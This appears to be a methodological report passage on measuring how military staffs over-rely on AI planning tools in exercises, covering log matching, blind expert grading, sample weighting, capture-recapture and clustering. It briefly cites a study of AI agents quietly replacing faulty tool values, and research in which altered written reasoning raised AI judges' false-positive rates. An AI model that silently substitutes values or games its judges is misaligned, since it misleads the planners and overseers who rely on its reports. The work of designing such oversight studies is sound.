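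If an observer sees a planner using a chatbot but the log has no matching request, the planner may have used a colleague's account or a different tool. The analyst should keep the episode and mark it as unlogged, since dropping it would limit the study to tools that keep records. If the unit reports that staff verified every output but observers saw no check in 12 of 40 episodes, the report may describe the unit's rule rather than its practice. The analyst should not average the two, because the result would measure neither the rule nor the practice.

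Some cases will stay unresolved. Suppose a staff received 40 wrong outputs. It used 16 and did not use 18, and the records conflict on the other six. Its over-reliance rate is between 40% (16 of 40) and 55% (22 of 40). Publishing that range is safer than having the six cases decided by a committee that already knows which result the sponsor prefers.

### Grading outputs afterwards

Experts can establish ground truth after the exercise by grading a sample of the tool's outputs. They should not know which outputs the staff used, because one that appeared in a published order looks more credible than one that was discarded. Each grader would get the output, the documents the tool could have read and the simulation's record for that moment, but not the final order, the observers' notes or the result of the battle.

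*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle faulty results from their tools, provides a model for the sampling. An automatic detector had flagged 1,020 events as showing a certain behaviour and left 2,148 unflagged. The researchers drew 30 events from each group, shuffled them and hid the flags from two human annotators. They then weighted the results by group size.

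The weighting matters a great deal. Suppose a staff used 1,000 outputs and left 200 unused, and experts grade 60 of each:

| | Outputs in the log | Graded | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 1,000 | 60 | 6 (10%) | 100 |
| Not used | 200 | 60 | 24 (40%) | 80 |

The estimated over-reliance rate is 100 ÷ 180, or 56%. Without the weights, it would be 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. The 56% depends heavily on six wrong outputs, so the true rate could easily be 40% or 70%.

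The annotators in that study agreed in 32 of 35 events on which value the AI had carried forward, but in only 24 of 42 on whether it had quietly replaced a faulty value (kappa = 0.17). Graders of staff work will probably also agree more often on narrow questions, such as "Does the annex give 70 tonnes?", than on broad ones, such as "Was this a sound summary?"

However, narrow questions can miss what an output leaves out. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis for ten invented crises. Most of the team work for Scale AI, which makes Donovan. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and the best model met 62% of them. Of the failures to include required content, about 60% were outright omissions, under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, and 28% were unclassified.

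An AI summary of a corps order might give the right load limit but leave out an instruction not to cross before dawn. A staff that copies the summary has relied too heavily on the tool, even though the log contains no false statements. Graders should therefore read the corps order and list what a sound summary must contain before they see any output.

Even experienced planners disagree about such lists. Four of them graded the same 190 items for MA-Bench, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.42 for their agreement, and they split two against two on 26 items. An odd number of graders avoids ties, but the study should still report how often they were divided. The benchmark has no human-written analyses to compare with the models', partly because a team needs a week or more to write one. An exercise produces human work anyway, so researchers could mix some of it into the graders' packets.

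An AI model did most of the grading for MA-Bench, and it agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with one another. Grading this way would save a lot of labour. But *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) cites research in which changing an AI agent's written reasoning, while keeping its actions the same, raised the false-positive rates of AI judges by up to 90%. The paper recommends using such judges for exploration and triage rather than certification. In an exercise, an AI judge could pick out suspicious outputs for people to grade, as long as people also graded a random sample of the rest.

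### Errors that nobody found

Suppose observers find 12 AI errors during an exercise, and reviewers who read the logs find 15. Nine errors are on both lists, so the two groups have found 18 between them (12 + 15 − 9). A method called capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many errors both groups missed. The log reviewers found 9 of the observers' 12, or 75%. If they found 75% of all errors, their 15 came from a total of 20:

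estimated total = 12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20

About two errors therefore went undetected. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, and a common method gives a 95% interval of 18 to about 27 for the total number of errors.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses the same formula and lists four conditions for it. For a military staff, they would mean:

- **Independence:** finding an error in one way must not make people more or less likely to find it in the other, so log reviewers must not see the observers' notes.
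- **Correct matching:** analysts must recognise the same error on both lists, even if it appears in three drafts.
- **Equal chances:** every error must be about as easy to find as any other.
- **A closed population:** both groups must be looking for errors in the same outputs from the same period.

Independence and equal chances of detection are the hardest to achieve, because some errors are obvious to everybody. Suppose there are 26 errors, 16 obvious and 10 subtle. Observers find 12 obvious ones and no subtle ones. Log reviewers also find 12 obvious ones, nine of which the observers found too, plus three subtle ones. The counts are again 12, 15 and 9, so the formula again gives 20, six too few.

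AI reviewers may not solve this, because two of them reviewing the same log would probably miss some of the same things. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems looked for errors that researchers had planted in astrophysics papers. Ten systems found a reasonable number of the errors. Across pairs of those ten, the average correlation between the errors they caught was 0.39, where 0 would mean that they overlapped no more than their success rates implied.

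The estimate can also be much too high. If observers mainly watch the plans section while log reviewers concentrate on logistics, they may have only two errors in common, and the formula would give 90 errors. In a hospital study, *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, reviewers of patient records found adverse events in 441 patients, while incident reports, complaints and claims involved 348 patients. Only 16 patients were in both groups. The formula would give about 9,600 patients, which is meaningless because a complaint need not concern an adverse event. An observer's list of "problems with the AI" might similarly include slow screens and ugly formatting, so experts should confirm that every item is an error before anyone applies the formula.

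A third list helps reveal dependence between lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources and warns that positive dependence makes the estimated total too low. The after-action report could be the third list, but its writers have usually talked to the observers. A list compiled by an officer from another unit, who compares the published orders with the corps order, would be more independent.

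Every method may miss the same errors. *One note in three* (2026), which reports an audit of 565 notes that AI products wrote from medical consultations, acknowledges that its figures leave out any error no reviewer proposes, so they can only undercount. Capture-recapture corrects for errors that people missed by chance, but not for a fault in the source documents that misleads the tool, the observers and the log reviewers.

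### No errors in 60 outputs

If experts grade 60 outputs and find no errors, the tool may still make mistakes fairly often. If 5% of its outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three. After n cases without an error, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3 ÷ n, which here is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. If the staff received 2,000 outputs, up to about 100 of them could be wrong.

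The rule applies only if researchers drew the 60 outputs at random and independently. Sixty answers about one well-formatted annex would be weak evidence of how well the tool handles badly scanned ones. The rule also requires graders to notice every error. If they notice only three in four, the upper limit rises to about 6.5%. The Air Force reported no hallucinations in its DASH 3 trial, but readers can't calculate an upper limit for that trial because the Breaking Defense account doesn't include the number of outputs checked.

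A sample without errors contains no evidence about over-reliance, because the staff had no wrong outputs to use or reject. They may have checked every output or none. If the tool is very accurate, researchers would need a much larger sample or, where consent rules allow, some planted errors.

### Three hundred episodes in three headquarters

Three hundred episodes of AI use provide less information than their number suggests if 100 come from each of three headquarters. Episodes within a headquarters will resemble one another, since the same chief of staff sets the rules and the same few planners ask most of the questions. Researchers describe this resemblance with a within-group correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the headquarters makes no difference and 1 if all episodes in a headquarters turn out the same way.

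*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a formula for the resulting loss of information, called the design effect, where m is the number of cases per group:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1) = 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9

Dividing 300 by 10.9 gives about 28, so the 300 episodes provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. If observers saw a check in 40% of the episodes, a simple 95% interval would run from about 22% to 58%, compared with about 34% to 46% if all 300 were independent.

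Collecting more episodes at the same headquarters hardly helps. Three headquarters with 1,000 episodes each would provide about as much information as 30 independent episodes. Thirty headquarters with ten episodes each would provide as much as about 158, although visiting them would cost far more. If researchers have a choice, they should send small teams to many exercises rather than one large team to a single exercise.

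The calculation assumes equal groups and a known correlation. The educational studies found that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, but military staffs may differ, and three headquarters are too few to estimate the correlation well. At a correlation of 0.01, the 300 episodes would be worth about 151 independent ones, and at 0.2 only about 14. According to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard error by about 4% with ten cases per group and by 41% with 100.

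If all three headquarters use the same model, they may not be independent of one another either. A model that misreads one kind of table could produce the same wrong figure in each, and an analyst could then mistake one fault for three separate errors.

### Measures fixed in advance

Analysts who combine three kinds of record have many chances to choose the answer they prefer. After seeing the results, they could count a glance as a check, drop the chaotic first night, or switch the main measure from over-reliance to planning speed. To prevent this, researchers can give a short plan to someone outside the project before the exercise. The plan should name the main measure, define what counts as an output and as a check, and state how the analysts will draw samples and handle missing or conflicting records.

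The study should also rank errors by importance. In MA-Bench, meeting a critically important requirement earns nine points, including a useful detail earns two, and making the worst kind of wrong move loses nine. The team fixed these weights before grading. For an army staff, a wrong load limit might count for nine and a misspelt unit name for two, unless the misspelling sends the order to the wrong unit.

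Researchers will still find mistakes in their own plan. Between its study of the planners and the final freeze, the MA-Bench team restored one requirement, reworded five and corrected 13 whose pass and fail conditions were reversed. It documented the changes, so readers can judge them. An exercise study could also permit corrections if it published both versions of the plan and the date of each change.

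### Who holds the records

The people who hold the records have often had an interest in the outcome. In the Marine college exercises, Chapa and Cantu relied on the vendor's view of usage rates. At Project Convergence 2021, according to Thompson, the data collection and analysis team included members from across Army Futures Command, which was leading the experiment. Even if the team was scrupulous, it was checking its own organisation's work.

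A better custodian would be a university, an audit agency or another service's research laboratory, with the necessary clearances. The custodian could copy the log every night, compute a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character), and send the hash to the vendor, the sponsor and the unit. MA-Bench similarly uses hashes to confirm that each model receives the right documents. The vendor's engineers would still explain what the log's fields mean, since outsiders might misread them.

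A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the copied log, but the software may have failed to record some requests. The observers can partly check for this with their test requests. If an observer sends 20 and only 17 appear in the log, about 15% are missing. Even if all 20 appear, the log could be missing up to about 14% of all requests.

Storing the records with a custodian outside the chain of command creates another place from which secrets could leak, and someone has to pay for it. The sponsor can pay, as long as the contract prevents it from editing the records or ending the study when it dislikes the early results. Release rules may still keep the findings secret.

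### The burden on the unit

A combined study takes up time and space that the unit needs for training. Two minutes of questions after each of 150 episodes would take five hours of its officers' time. Interviewing them after only a third of the episodes would cut that to 100 minutes. Those episodes should be chosen at random, because officers would soon notice if the questions came only after mistakes.

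Large experiments already accept many observers. At Project Convergence Capstone 6, one official's duties included making sure observers and assessors were in the right place at the right time, according to the U.S. Army. But a brigade's command post may have room for only two extra people, so the study would have to rely on logs for most of the desks.

Units will tolerate a study more readily if they get something from it. Researchers could give the commander a timeline of the unit's orders each evening, with names removed. But a staff that learns on Monday that it missed a load limit will probably check more carefully on Tuesday, so the analysts would have to treat the days before and after the feedback as different conditions. Saving the feedback until the end would make the data cleaner, but the unit would get less out of the training. Most commanders would want the timeline immediately,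 and researchers should probably provide it then.

### What researchers have proposed and tried

The proposals of 2026 are becoming more ambitious because the tools are designed to do more. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and concluded that testers should judge the whole chain of steps such agents take, not just the final answer. For example, an agent may give the right load limit despite consulting the wrong annex, then give the wrong limit the next time.

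Records are also harder to join when an agent works through a chain of steps. The agent may produce a different plan from the same request, so analysts can't recreate a lost output by repeating the request. It may also carry its own guesses from one shift to the next, and the relieving officer may be unable to tell them from reported facts. A single episode could therefore begin with one officer on Monday night and end with another on Wednesday.

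Richard and colleagues also point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. They recommend recording when operators reject an agent's advice and why, which would require both a log and an observer. But they ran no experiments and left methods for assessing human supervision to future work. Classified programmes may already do some of what they propose.

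Armed forces and researchers have tried several parts of a combined study separately:

| Part of the study | Where they tried it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Matching observers' notes with true positions | ACCES, division exercises from the late 1980s | AI tools |
| Joining software logs, recorded discussions and true positions | RAID wargames, 2004–2006 | Freedom to reject the software's advice |
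| Assessing plans without knowing which team used AI | GIDE 9, 2024 | Published scores |
| Joining surveys with usage rates | Marine college exercises, 2024–2025 | A check of whether outputs were right |
| Having a research body other than the vendors collect performance data | DASH 2, 2025 | A published count of bad plans that crews accepted |

The RAID games came closest to a full study, but they were experiments built around the software. GIDE 9 is a better model for a working exercise because supply officers from working headquarters tested the AI. Its director said on a CSIS webcast, according to Breaking Defense, that the AI could show its sources so that people could check them. Observers could have recorded how often anyone checked. No public account appears to describe an exercise in which researchers traced AI outputs from the log through the staff's work to the published order,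 graded them blind and estimated how many errors everyone had missed.

COA-GPT, an Army Research Laboratory system that generates and compares courses of action, would suit such a study. It was part of Capstone 6, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory runs regular experiments with soldiers and can swap the system's components without rebuilding it, so it could give two staffs the same problem and different models. The laboratory lists how generative AI shifts the responsibilities of planning staffs as a question for future work.
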